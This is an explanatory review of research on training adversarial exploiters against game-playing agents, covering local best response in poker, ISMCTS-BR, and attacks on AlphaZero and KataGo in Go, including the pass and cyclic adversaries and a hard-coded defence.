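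The loss has the same three terms as AlphaZero's. The first, $(z - v)^2$, is the squared difference between the game's result $z$ and the value head's estimate $v$. If the estimate was 0.2, the term is $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$ when the exploiter wins and $(-1 - 0.2)^2 = 1.44$ when it loses. If the exploiter wins 90% of its games from a position and loses the rest, the average of this term is lowest at $v = 0.8$.

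In self-play, the value head learns to predict the result when both sides play like the agent itself, whereas in victim-play it learns to predict the result against one particular victim. A position that is lost against good play can therefore have a value close to +1 if this victim usually misplays it. Such values help the exploiter set up long plans. Once a late position has a high value, a search that starts several moves earlier can steer towards it. The exploiter then reaches that position in more of its games, and the positions leading up to it gain high values too.

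The second term, $-\sum_a q_a \log p_a$, compares the policy head's probabilities $p_a$ with the search's visit shares $q_a$. Suppose the search gave 80% of its visits to move B and 20% to move A. The term is about 2.41 if the policy head gave B only 5%, 0.69 if it gave both moves 50%, and 0.50, the minimum, if it matched the search exactly. Training reduces the term by raising B's prior toward 80%, so the next search in a similar position will try B earlier and more often. An early version of the Timbers preprint prints a plus sign instead of the minus, which would make training push the policy head away from the search's choices.

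The third term, which penalizes large weights, has much less influence than the other two. Timbers and colleagues set its coefficient $c$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ in their hidden-information experiments.

In poker, the network's input contains only what the exploiter can see. The value head can't give separate estimates for the victim's strong and weak hands, so it learns an average over them. The recorded games already contain these hands in the right proportions. In the betting example, the victim will have the strong hand in 80% of the recorded games in which it has just bet.

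Training on the final result $z$ also corrects some of the victim model's errors, because $z$ comes from a game in which the real victim chose every reply, whereas the model supplies replies only inside the search. In the two-move tree, suppose again that the model predicts a mistake 90% of the time and the real victim makes one 30% of the time. The search still values B at 0.8. But the exploiter keeps playing B and averaging −0.4, so the value head learns to value the position before that choice near −0.4. A search that starts earlier in the game and stops at this position will then tend to avoid it. The correction is incomplete because a search that starts at the position itself can still continue to the outcomes the model predicts.

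### Why the victim's turns are left out

In self-play, one program plays both sides, so every turn is a useful example of how the agent should play. In victim-play, the victim plays half of the turns. Wang and colleagues discard those turns because they want the exploiter to exploit the victim, not mimic it.

Keeping positions where the victim is to move in the training data would harm the policy head most. The policy head is trained to match the outcome of the exploiter's own search, and the exploiter doesn't search on the victim's turns. The only target available there would be the victim's move, and training on it would pull the exploiter towards the victim's style of play, including the mistakes the exploiter is supposed to punish. Learning to imitate the victim wouldn't help the search either, since the search can query the victim's network directly.

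Discarding these turns roughly halves the number of examples from each game. Generating games also takes most of the compute. Wang and colleagues report that it was the main computational demand of training, and Timbers and colleagues used about 128 specialised chips to play games but only 4 to train the network. To get more from each game, Wang and colleagues trained on each example up to four times before waiting for new data, much as KataGo's own training does. They also removed several features that make KataGo a versatile teaching tool but that an exploiter doesn't need, such as handicap games and random changes to White's compensation points.

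Besides the policy and value heads, KataGo's network has *auxiliary heads* that the exploiter can also learn from. They predict things such as the opponent's next move and which player will own each point of the board. These predictions are meant to speed up learning, because the layers that produce them also feed the policy and value heads. The search doesn't use them.

Auxiliary training targets, such as predicting who owns each point, are most useful to an exploiter early in training, when it loses almost every game. If every result is −1, the value head learns to predict −1 everywhere, and the search can't distinguish promising moves from hopeless ones. Ownership of each point still varies between lost games, so the network can learn which stones survive and which areas change hands. Wang and colleagues say this only partly solves the problem, and they combined it with a curriculum that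 starts with weaker versions of the victim.

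## Results in poker and small games

ISMCTS-BR generalises *local best response* (LBR), a poker method that Lisý and Bowling introduced in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) to measure how exploitable agents are in no-limit Texas hold'em. Players in this game can bet any amount up to all their chips, and the game is far too large to calculate exploitability exactly.

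### Local best response

In hold'em, each player has two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four betting rounds. LBR keeps a probability for every hand the victim might hold and updates it with Bayes' rule after each of the victim's actions, as ISMCTS-BR does. It then looks only one action ahead and values each action with a hand-made value function, which assumes that either the victim folds immediately or both players check and call until the end, with no further bets.

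Let $P$ be the number of chips in the pot, $c$ the number LBR must add to call, and $w$ its chance of having the better hand at the end. Folding counts as 0, and calling is worth

$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1 - w)c.$$

If LBR raises by $b$ chips, the victim folds with probability $f$. Let $w'$ be LBR's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. The raise is worth

$$U(b) = fP + (1 - f)\big[w'(P + b) - (1 - w')(c + b)\big].$$

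Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, there is nothing to call, and LBR has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 40. If a bet of 100 makes the victim fold half the time, and LBR beats the remaining hands 20% of the time, the bet is worth $50 + 0.5 \times (40 - 80) = 30$, so LBR checks. If the victim folds 70% of the time and LBR's chance against the remaining hands is still 20%, the bet is worth 58, so LBR bluffs.

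LBR plays legal poker, so its average winnings over many hands are a lower bound on what a best response would win. The usual unit is *milli-big-blinds per hand* (mbb/h), or thousandths of the big blind, the larger forced opening bet. A player who always folds loses 750 mbb/h, the average of losing one big blind in one seat and half of one in the other.

### How the allowed bets change the result

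LBR considers only a fixed list of bet sizes, and the choice of list has a large effect. Lisý and Bowling tested several lists against Slumbot, which finished second in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. In some tests, LBR had to check or call in the first two rounds and could choose freely only in the last two.

| Actions LBR could choose | Rounds with a free choice | Winnings against Slumbot (mbb/h) |
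|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All four | 522 |
| Fold, call | Last two | 496 |
| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | All four | 763 |
| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | Last two | 3,763 |
| Fold, call, bet the pot, bet everything | Last two | 4,020 |

Waiting helps because LBR is greedy. For example, against a simpler victim that always calls, with 200 big blinds per player, the best response waits until all the cards are out and then bets everything if it is more likely than not to win. It bets in half the hands and wins three quarters of those, for an average of $0.5 \times (0.75 - 0.25) \times 200 = 50$ big blinds per hand. LBR bets everything as soon as its chance of winning passes 50%, even if more cards are to come, and averages only 34 big blinds per hand. When it cannot bet until the last two rounds, it averages 49.

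A better choice of restrictions can't fully solve this problem. In *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic*, Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues (2020) tested LBR against their own no-limit agent. LBR won 46 chips per hand when it could only fold or call, but lost 519 when it could also bet the pot or go all-in. It lost 867 when it could make those bets only in the last two rounds, a restriction that had helped greatly against Slumbot. (Timbers and colleagues quote the 46 and 867 in mbb/h, but the original paper reports chips.) Extra options can't make a true best response worse, so the losses come from LBR's value function.

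In such cases LBR gives no information about how exploitable the agent is. Lisý and Bowling give an example with an agent that plans only for folding, calling, betting the pot and betting everything. A full best response limited to these actions wins 90 mbb/h against it, but LBR with the same actions loses 536 mbb/h. With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, LBR wins 2,403 mbb/h.

Lisý and Bowling used LBR to test four competition agents and found that each was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/h, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. These agents had learned a smaller version of poker that treats groups of similar hands as identical. LBR won about 4,700 mbb/h from two of them using only bet sizes included in that smaller version, so most of their weakness came from grouping the hands rather than from unfamiliar bets.

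Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) applied LBR in *DeepStack*, their work on an expert-level no-limit agent. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) still uses LBR, and testing one checkpoint took about 12 CPU-hours.

### Checking ISMCTS-BR against exact answers

ISMCTS-BR replaces LBR's single step with a tree search and LBR's assumption about checking and calling with a trained value head. Timbers and colleagues first tested it on victims whose exploitability was known or could be bounded. They report ApproximateNashConv as a percentage of NashConv, so 100% means the exploiter earned as much as an exact best response would.

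The weakest victims chose uniformly at random among their legal moves. Against them, ISMCTS-BR reached 98% in Leduc poker and 95% to 97% in four-, five- and six-card *Goofspiel*, a bidding game in which players spend cards to win point cards. It reached 96% to 99% on four small maps of *Scotland Yard*, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden fugitive through a transport network. It reached 90% in limit hold'em, where the exact value comes from Johanson and colleagues.

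The full Scotland Yard map, chess and Go are too large to calculate a best response exactly, so Timbers and colleagues assumed that one would win every game against random play. ISMCTS-BR reached 99% of that result on the Scotland Yard map, 90% in chess and 100% in Go. The chess exploiter had trouble finishing games, and in the 2020 preprint it drew about a tenth of them.

The next victims were simple poker policies that ignore their cards:

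| Game | Always fold | Always raise | Call or raise, half each | Always call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Limit hold'em | 100% | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| No-limit hold'em, four actions | 100% | at least 77% | at least 95% | 99% |

Two of the no-limit figures are minimums. The exact exploitability of those policies is unknown, so Timbers and colleagues divided by an upper bound of 50 big blinds per hand, and the true percentages may be higher. This caveat does not apply to the 89% in limit hold'em, where the exploiter missed about a ninth of the available winnings even though its opponent raises every time and is entirely predictable. Timbers and colleagues also used the simple policies to develop and debug the algorithm, so these tests are not fully independent.

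Timbers and colleagues also tested ISMCTS-BR against a harder victim, one whose play depends on the situation. They ran CFR+ for only ten iterations, which produces a sensible but still exploitable policy. Against it, ISMCTS-BR achieved 99.9%, 95.7% and 99.5% of the exact best response's value in Goofspiel with four, five and six cards, and between 94.9% and 99.9% on the small Scotland Yard maps. With more CFR+ iterations, ISMCTS-BR's result stayed close to the exact one, but the percentages became erratic because small misses matter more when there is little to win. For example, if a best response can win only 0.01, an exploiter that falls short by 0.005 scores 50%.

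### Errors from the neural network

The preprint also includes results that help separate the network's errors from those of the search. In Leduc poker, a version of the exploiter that stored a separate entry for each situation in a table reached 99.6% against random play, while a version that used a neural network instead reached 85.9%. The gap was smaller in *Liar's Dice*, a bluffing game played here with one hidden die per player, where the table version reached 97.4% and the network version 94.2%. A table does not need to generalise from one situation to another, but only small games have few enough situations to fit in one.

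Two of the preprint's victims were trained with A2C, a reinforcement learning algorithm. After 100,000 games of training, both were slightly more exploitable than random play. The exploiter's network reached 93% of the exact value in Leduc poker and 97% in Liar's Dice.

Ordinary matches would have greatly understated the Leduc agent's weakness. A CFR+ policy trained for 1,000 iterations, which is very close to perfect play, won 0.72 per game from it in either seat, or 1.44 over both. The exploiter won 4.46 over both seats. Near-perfect play avoids losing but does not specifically target an opponent's mistakes.

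### ISMCTS-BR against local best response

The exact values for limit hold'em allow a direct comparison of the two methods. The results below are sums over both seats, so always folding loses 1,500 mbb/h instead of 750.

| Victim | ISMCTS-BR | LBR | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| Random | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

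LBR does slightly better against the victim that always calls, because that victim behaves exactly as LBR's value function assumes. Against random play, LBR finds only 65% of the available winnings, compared with 90% for ISMCTS-BR. A random player may fold to any of several later bets, but LBR only counts the chance that it folds to the current one.

In the preprint, the exploiter scored 1,610 against always call, or 69% of the exact value, and 8,710 against random play, or 99%. In the later version of the paper, it did much better against always call and somewhat worse against random play, so a difference of ten percentage points between victims may reflect the details of training as much as the victims themselves.

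In no-limit hold'em, ISMCTS-BR won 47.9 big blinds per hand from the policy that calls or raises with equal probability, about twice LBR's best result of 24.4. Against Slumbot, ISMCTS-BR could fold, call, bet the pot or go all in during any round, and it won 1,259 mbb/h. This is more than LBR won when it could choose freely in all four rounds (522 or 763), but much less than the 3,763 and 4,020 that LBR won after checking or calling through the first two.

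Timbers and colleagues suggest that this restriction, which Lisý and Bowling had tuned by hand for poker, made the difference. ISMCTS-BR could also have checked or called for two rounds and then chosen among the same four actions, as LBR did when it won 4,020. A best response with those actions available must therefore win at least that much on average, allowing for sampling error, and ISMCTS-BR won less than a third of that. However, the opponents differed slightly, because LBR played the original Slumbot and ISMCTS-BR played a reconstruction based on files from Slumbot's author.

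### The cost of learning a best response

When an exact best response can be calculated, learning one takes far longer. According to the preprint, calculating an exact best response to a policy stored as a table takes 30 microseconds in Leduc poker, while learning one takes 150 seconds, five million times as long. Timbers and colleagues therefore recommend the exact method wherever it is practical, and they see no reason to stop using LBR in poker. Unlike LBR, ISMCTS-BR can also be used in games without a known value function as simple as poker's, which assumes that players check and call to the end.

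Some methods also fall between exact calculation and learning from sampled games. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes a search that looks a limited number of moves ahead but keeps using its model of the opponent beyond that limit. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, the search can compute a best response in a single backward pass through its tree. An earlier method that relied on a neural network's value estimates had to solve the tree iteratively.

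### From poker to searching victims

The victims in these poker and small-game tests follow a simple rule, a trained network or, in Slumbot's case, a strategy computed in advance. Because they don't run a search before each move, the exploiter can query their actual move probabilities. The high percentages in small games therefore don't include the error caused by predicting a searching victim's replies from its policy head alone.

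Most of these victims are also easy to beat, so even an untrained exploiter has some wins to learn from. The exploiter fell well short of LBR's earlier result against Slumbot, the only strong agent in the group.

Timbers and colleagues tested their exploiter in Connect Four only against random play, where it reached 100%. Tests against stronger opponents might have made the game a useful intermediate case, since it has no hidden information and is much smaller than chess or Go.

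## Results against AlphaZero in chess and Go

AlphaZero was harder to exploit than most of the poker and small-game agents, because it plays well and searches before every move. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against AlphaZero-style agents in chess and Go. In chess the exploiters beat only an early checkpoint of the agent, but in Go they won games against much stronger agents.

These results come from two papers with almost the same title but different experiments. The 2020 preprint is *Approximate exploitability: Learning a best response in large games*. The 2022 IJCAI paper drops "in large games" from the title, and its experiments also appear in the fourth version of the preprint. The two papers are easy to confuse because the newest version of the preprint, dated November 2022, reprints the 2020 text. Chess against a trained victim appears only in the 2020 text, and a comparison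 of two Go victims appears only in the 2022 text.

### Chess: one early checkpoint

In the chess experiments, Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against checkpoints from different stages of the victim's training. The exploiter learned to beat the checkpoint from 50,000 steps, but no checkpoint from 100,000 steps or later. The pattern was the same in three runs, so one unlucky run can't explain it.

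The preprint is inconsistent about the victim's training and strength. It gives the training length as 400,000 steps in one place and 550,000 in another. It also reports in one place that the victim beats the chess program Stockfish at level 5, and in another that it is roughly comparable to level 0. Stockfish's levels run from 0 to 20, so the victim was a modest player in either case, far weaker than the original AlphaZero.

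The victim was only modestly strong, and Stockfish at full strength would presumably beat it in most games. A strong response to the victim therefore existed, but the exploiter didn't find it.

Timbers and colleagues' explanation is that an exploiter that never wins gets no learning signal. When the value head predicts −1 everywhere, the search can only distribute its visits according to the priors. The policy head then trains on visit shares that roughly copy its own output, so it hardly changes.

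Very rare wins would help only a little. An exploiter that wins one game in 10,000 and loses the rest averages −0.9998, which is only 0.0002 better than losing every game. A neural network's ordinary errors are much larger than that difference.

This account fits the sharp cutoff between 50,000 and 100,000 steps. A new exploiter plays almost at random, but it can still win some games against a weak checkpoint and learn from those wins. Once the victim is good enough to beat near-random play every time, the exploiter has no wins to learn from.

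This explanation is less complete for chess than it would be for Go because chess games can end in a draw, so an exploiter that never wins but sometimes draws still gets a training signal. It may then get stuck at a later stage. Suppose it can draw every game by playing safely, while a riskier line wins 20% of the time, loses 40% and draws the rest. The riskier line averages −0.2, so training moves the exploiter away from it, even if practice would eventually have raised its average above zero. This could explain the failure only if the exploiter learned to draw regularly.

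Too little training is at least as plausible an explanation. The preprint's experiments ran for one day, using 64 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to play games and 4 to train the network. The exploiter also had trouble finishing games against random play, even though it had many wins to learn from in that test, which suggests limited training or some other flaw in the method.

The victim's remaining weaknesses may also have been hard to reach from the exploiter's starting point. If the exploiter needs 40 good moves in a row before the victim makes a mistake, it gets no reward for playing only the first 20 well. This is close to Timbers and colleagues' explanation, but it suggests a different remedy, since more games of the same kind might never produce a win. Training might succeed if it started with an exploiter that already beats the 50,000-step checkpoint and then used slightly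 later checkpoints as opponents.

The 2022 experiments used a related curriculum in Go but didn't repeat the test in chess. The only chess result from 2022 is the 90% against random play, in the fourth version of the preprint. Timbers and colleagues leave that figure out of the conference paper but still mention chess in a footnote to the table. The chess results therefore show that one training method failed against a victim of modest strength. They are poor evidence that AlphaZero is harder to exploit in chess than in Go.

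### Later neural chess engines

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine trained by AlphaZero's method, would be an obvious victim for a new attempt. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) calls it the strongest neural-network chess engine. The version in that study has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Anyone can run Leela's code, so an exploiter could query its policy head during search.

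No preprint since June 2024 appears to report an exploiter trained against Leela or any other neural chess engine. Engine developers also share results on forums and chat servers, so informal attempts may exist.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* analyses how Leela's network represents future moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) also looks inside the network and examines how its priors affect the full engine during search. Its main claim, stated in the subtitle, is that "learned priors override look-ahead". If the priors kept the search away from an important reply, an exploiter could use that weakness, but neither study trains an opponent to bring about such positions.

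*Search-contempt* (2025), which comes closer to exploitation, proposes a modified tree search for training AlphaZero-like engines with less computing power. The idea came from odds chess, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. That player would usually lose against perfect play, and so has to choose moves that invite mistakes. An exploiter also relies on mistakes, but it learns which ones a particular frozen victim makes.

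### Go in 2020: dead stones on the board

The 2020 Go exploiter had more success. Timbers and colleagues found that it exploited an error at the end of the game, when the victim had a winning position but hadn't captured some of the exploiter's dead stones (stones that their owner can't save). The usual computer rules count dead stones as live unless the opponent captures them.

A few such stones can lose the victim far more points than they occupy. Under computer rules, an empty area belongs to a player only if it borders only that player's stones. Suppose the victim has 110 stones and a single territory of 90 points, three of which hold dead exploiter stones. The exploiter holds the other 161 points of the board.

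| | Victim | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Dead stones removed, as in human play | 110 + 90 = 200 | 161 |
| Dead stones left on the board | 110 | 161 + 3 = 164 |

Because the three stones are still on the board, the territory's 87 empty points border both colours and count for neither player. The victim goes from 39 points ahead to 54 behind, not counting any compensation points for White. It could have prevented this without losing any points by capturing the stones first, since a stone placed in one's own territory scores the same as the empty point it fills.

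Timbers and colleagues trace the mistake to a policy head that gave passing a low prior, a value head that predicted a certain win for the victim, and a search that was too small to correct them.

The game ends when both players pass in succession. The victim's search gets the true result from the rules only when a simulated line includes the final pass. Otherwise it relies on the value head, which evaluates the dead stones as harmless. After the victim has passed, for example, its search has to consider that the exploiter might pass too. The prior on that reply may be low, because a player who is behind normally has no reason to end the game.

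The value head's certainty makes the low prior matter more. If the value head predicts the same win for the victim after every reply, the value term in PUCT doesn't distinguish between replies, and the search distributes its visits roughly in proportion to the priors. A reply with a prior of $p$ then gets its first visit after about $1/p$ visits to the position. For a prior of one in 10,000, that is about 10,000 visits, far more than a search of 800 simulations would make.

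A larger search alone could find the error. The first line to include the exploiter's final pass would end in a loss for the victim, and most later lines would include that pass too because it is the exploiter's best reply. The average value of the victim's pass would fall, and the search would switch to another move, such as capturing the dead stones.

When AlphaZero is nearly certain to win, its training also gives it little incentive to capture dead stones. Its value head predicts only who wins, so capturing the stones and ignoring them can both have a value near +1. Self-play is unlikely to correct this often, because the opponent is a copy of the same network and has the same low prior on the pass that would win it the game.

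This exploit is a real but narrow weakness under computer rules. The victim would have won under human rules, and the exploit doesn't show that the victim misjudged the fighting earlier in the game. Training an exploiter was useful in practice because Timbers and colleagues used the lost games to find a specific error that they could explain. Wang and colleagues later found a similar passing error in KataGo.

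### Go in 2022: two ways to train a value head

In their 2022 experiments, Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against two AlphaZero agents that ran 800 search simulations before each move. The two agents differed in how their value heads were trained.

The first used AlphaZero's standard method, which trains the value head on the final result $z$. The second used the value head's own estimate from 25 moves later. If $v_t$ is the estimate at move $t$, and all estimates are from the same player's point of view, the two methods reduce

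$$(z - v_t)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (v_{t+25} - v_t)^2.$$

For a position at move 100 of a game that Black eventually wins, the first method trains the value head towards +1 for Black. If the value head gave Black 0.6 at move 125, the second method trains it towards 0.6 instead. A blunder at move 200 that changes the winner would reverse the first target but wouldn't affect the second. The second method therefore gives a steadier signal, but any error in the estimate at move 125 carries over to the target for move 100.

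The agent trained on later estimates was clearly stronger. The agent trained on final results won only 23.25% of the games between them. This is a gap of 207 points on the Elo scale, which converts expected win rates into rating differences.

The exploiters, however, won about 40% of games against the stronger agent and only about 20% against the weaker one. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the weaker agent, which was trained on final results, was less exploitable. A developer who compared the two only in direct matches would choose the stronger agent and overlook its worst-case performance. They add that the worst case may matter less in practice if attackers have little access to the agent.

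The reason the stronger agent lost more often to its exploiter is uncertain. One possibility is that training on later estimates preserves errors in unusual positions. If the value head wrongly evaluates a group of stones as safe, the error can persist in the targets for earlier moves until the correct value has propagated back from the end of the game, 25 moves at a time. Training on final results corrects all the positions from that game at once. The published win rates don't test this explanation. The paper also doesn't describe how the exploiters won, so some of the wins may have come from end-of-game errors like the one in 2020.

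The win rates are also weaker evidence of exploitability than they appear. An exploiter that wins 20% of its games averages −0.6, and one that wins 40% averages −0.2. Exploitability can't be negative, so neither figure gives a useful lower bound. A copy of the victim would average 0, because it would win half its games when the two sides alternate colours.

| Opponent | Wins against the agent trained on final results | Wins against the agent trained on later estimates |
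|---|---|---|
| Trained exploiter | about 20% | about 40% |
| Copy of the same agent | 50% | 50% |
| The other agent | 76.75% | 23.25% |

The best bound in this table for the agent trained on final results comes from the other agent, which wins 76.75% of their games and so averages about 0.54. The agent trained on final results is supposedly the less exploitable victim, but its exploitability is at least 0.54 if the two agents played each colour equally often. The table gives no bound above zero for the other victim. The ranking could still be right, because lower bounds can't show which of two agents is more exploitable. The 20% and 40% are better evidence about training effort, because with the same method and amount of training, an exploiter made more progress against the stronger player.

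Timbers and colleagues report that a curriculum later raised the exploiters' win rate to around 90%, while Wang and colleagues read the graph as showing 65% at the full 800 simulations. Both figures are above one half, so both give a meaningful bound. The 90% figure gives an average of 0.8, and the 65% figure gives 0.3.

The exploiters needed much less computing power than their victims. Each experiment ran for 100,000 training steps, with about 128 TPUs playing games. Each step used 2,048 examples, or about 205 million in total, counting repeats. The reported win rates are averages over the last five network updates, which makes them less sensitive to one lucky checkpoint.

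According to Wang and colleagues, the victim came from *Student of Games* (2021), which describes a single learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information. That project also trained a replica of AlphaZero for 800,000 steps, with 3,500 programs playing games at once, each on its own TPU. The exploiters trained for an eighth as many steps and used about 1/27 as many chips for playing games. The difference in total compute also depends on how long each run lasted and which generation of chips it used.

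### How well the Go victim played

The AlphaZero replica is proprietary and has never played a rated game against a human or a match against KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated its strength from its results against other programs. In private correspondence, Timbers and colleagues told them that the replica used the original code, trained for the full 800,000 steps and matched the original AlphaZero in internal tests.

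*Student of Games* gives the replica's Elo lead over two older Go programs, GnuGo and Pachi. Wang and colleagues took each program's approximate level among human players, added the replica's lead, and converted the result to the scale of the Go Ratings website. The top human on that scale had 3,845 points at the time.

| Program used for comparison | Assumed human level | Replica's lead in Elo | Replica's estimated rating |
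|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi, 10,000 simulations | 2 dan (strong amateur) | 1,868 | 3,813 |
| Pachi, 100,000 simulations | at most 4 dan | 1,230 | 3,419 |
| GnuGo, level 10 | 10 to 11 kyu (casual player) | 2,099 | 3,174 |

The highest estimate puts the replica just below the best human, the middle one around the world's top 100, and the lowest around the top 300. The three estimates of the same agent differ by more than 600 points because the comparison programs are so much weaker. A player who trails by 1,868 points should win about one game in 47,000, so direct matches can't measure such a gap. The estimates have to be based on chains of intermediate opponents.

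Wang and colleagues made a fourth estimate by comparing the replica, through later DeepMind programs, with the version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat the professional Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. They placed the replica about 30 points above Lee Sedol. A weakness of this estimate is that it assumes Lee Sedol's strength relative to AlphaGo would be the same with one second per move as with the two hours each player had in the match.

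The estimates range from roughly the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman. In the main text, Wang and colleagues give a somewhat narrower range, from at least the top 200 to possibly superhuman. Every estimate assumes that strength is transitive, so that leads can be added along a chain of opponents. Exploiters violate this assumption, but the programs in these chains weren't trained to beat one particular opponent.

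The estimates also cover only one agent, while the ratings of the two victims of 2022 were 207 points apart. Since Timbers and colleagues described the replica as identical to the original AlphaZero, the estimates probably apply to the victim trained on final results. The other victim's rating would then be about 3,380 to 4,020, and the top of that range is above every human player's rating.

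## Results against KataGo

Anyone can download KataGo, and people and other programs have played it many times, so its strength is easier to establish than that of DeepMind's private AlphaZero replica. Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit because it is far stronger than any human at a game where the opponent always tries to win.

The attacker could run the victim's network on any position but not read its weights. This restriction was voluntary, since KataGo's weights are public. In a game, the attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

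The main victim was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time. Without search, it plays at about the level of a top-100 European player or a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate its rating at about 2,738 Elo without search, 3,063 with 8 visits and 4,500 with 512 visits, compared with 3,845 for the best human at the time. They consider it superhuman beyond 128 visits. As with AlphaZero, these estimates are sums of rating differences along a chain of opponents. But with thousands of visits, the victim's lead over humans is so large that an error of a few hundred points would still leave it superhuman.

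### The pass-adversary

The first exploiter, the *pass-adversary*, takes one corner and leaves the rest of the board to KataGo. *Adversarial policies in Go*, from the research organisation FAR AI, explains that the exploiter then scatters weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes before doing so. The exploiter passes too, which ends the game. The exploiter's corner contains no enemy stones, so it counts in full. The empty points in KataGo's much larger area count for neither player because the exploiter's stones remain there, as in Timbers and colleagues' games against AlphaZero.

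With 600 visits per move, the pass-adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It trained for about 92,000 games and used 20.4 GPU-days on Nvidia V100s, which is 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and its predicted winning margin averaged 134.5 points, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

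The exploiter's network is much smaller than KataGo's, but its typical error in estimating the score of these games was about 2 points, compared with about 223 for KataGo. A neural network can therefore learn to judge these positions if it trains on them. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's self-play games contained very few such positions.

Hand-written programs that follow a fixed rule can sometimes provoke the mistake too. One that plays random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. These programs won mostly because of White's compensation points and almost never won as Black, while the pass-adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points. An older KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game to the edge program and to one that played random moves anywhere. None of these programs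 worked well once either network searched with four or more visits.

### The dispute over scoring

Go players immediately objected to the first version of Wang and colleagues' paper. In the LessWrong discussion, one player wrote that KataGo had passed because it correctly judged the exploiter's stones to be dead. If two humans disagreed about those stones, they would resume the game, and KataGo would win. On this view, the exploiter had only taken advantage of the automatic scoring.

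Other critics claimed that KataGo had trained under different rules. Its self-play games used Tromp-Taylor rules, except that players didn't have to capture dead stones inside *pass-alive* territory, because the scoring program removed them. If the exploiter's games had not included this exception, KataGo would have learned to pass under one set of rules and lost under another.

Adam Gleave, a co-author, answered on Reddit that the tests used the same modified rules as KataGo's training, but that KataGo's territory in the lost games was not pass-alive. Territory is pass-alive only if the opponent could never capture the stones around it, even if their owner passed every remaining turn. KataGo's large, loosely held areas didn't meet this condition.

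Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player, noticed that the exploiter's corner wasn't pass-alive either, and asked why KataGo hadn't won on White's compensation points. Gleave replied that the corner didn't need to be pass-alive, because it contained no white stones and so bordered only black ones. A single white stone there, even a dead one, would have stopped the corner from counting as Black's territory, and KataGo would have won.

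Pelrine had first argued that the exploit was entirely about the rules. After this exchange, he concluded that the rules did not fully explain it, and he later joined the project as its Go expert. The player who had objected on LessWrong also withdrew the claim and agreed that KataGo was playing badly in positions unlike those in its training.

KataGo also has an option that makes it pass earlier as a courtesy to human opponents, but Wang and colleagues had switched it off. KataGo's creator, David Wu, told them that a few percent of the training data used the rules in their tests, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting rule sets that differed only in details irrelevant to the exploit, such as whether players may capture their own stones. KataGo had therefore trained for these rules and was configured to use them. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that it may still have seen too few positions of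 this kind to learn when passing was dangerous.

A different criticism, about search, turned out to be right. In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo with "enough search to be near-superhuman", which meant 64 visits. According to the LessWrong discussion, Wu couldn't reproduce this and found that even a tiny amount of search stopped KataGo from making the losing passes. On Reddit, he added that 64 visits might be near-superhuman in ordinary positions, but not in positions so different from those KataGo trained on.

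Wang and colleagues then repeated the tests with settings closer to those of normal matches, and the pass-adversary could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more. The adversary's wins remain valid against KataGo's policy head under computer rules, but they are little evidence of how the program performs as most people use it.

Wu nevertheless thought the research was good and pointed out that similar failures occur without an attacker. In an opening called Mi Yuting's flying dagger, the best play involves many unusual moves that programs such as Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo had rarely explored in self-play. Human players who had studied the opening could exploit the resulting mistakes. KataGo avoided them only because Wu had manually added variations of this opening to its training.

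### A hard-coded defence

To test whether early passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code so that the program can pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. The code also forbids moves inside that territory, because KataGo, unable to pass, might otherwise fill in its own empty points until the exploiter could capture its stones. The network and the search stayed the same.

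The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against the defended program. This confirms that it could beat KataGo only through the early passes.

The defence weakens KataGo slightly, by about 30 Elo points. The defended program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. It also plays on long after a game is decided, which annoys human opponents, and it mishandles the seki positions described earlier. The defence depends on an algorithm specific to Go and addresses only one known mistake.

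Wang and colleagues then trained a second exploiter, the *cyclic-adversary*, against the defended program, again starting from random weights. The cyclic-adversary never uses the passing trick to win.

### How the cyclic attack works

In Go, connected stones of the same colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one. The cyclic-adversary wins by capturing one very large group that forms a ring.

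In FAR AI's *Game analysis*, Pelrine describes a typical game in which the exploiter plays White. The exploiter's opening moves are poor, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 90%. At move 20, the exploiter starts building a small square group that any normal player would consider dead. Elsewhere it plays close to the edge and lets KataGo take the centre.

KataGo surrounds the small group with stones that connect into a ring. From move 74 onwards, the exploiter gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo is already strong in that area, which may be why it leaves many of these moves unanswered. KataGo could still save the ring and win by a huge margin until the exploiter plays move 189. Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might find the saving move, but KataGo plays elsewhere. The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo never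 gets a chance to recover.

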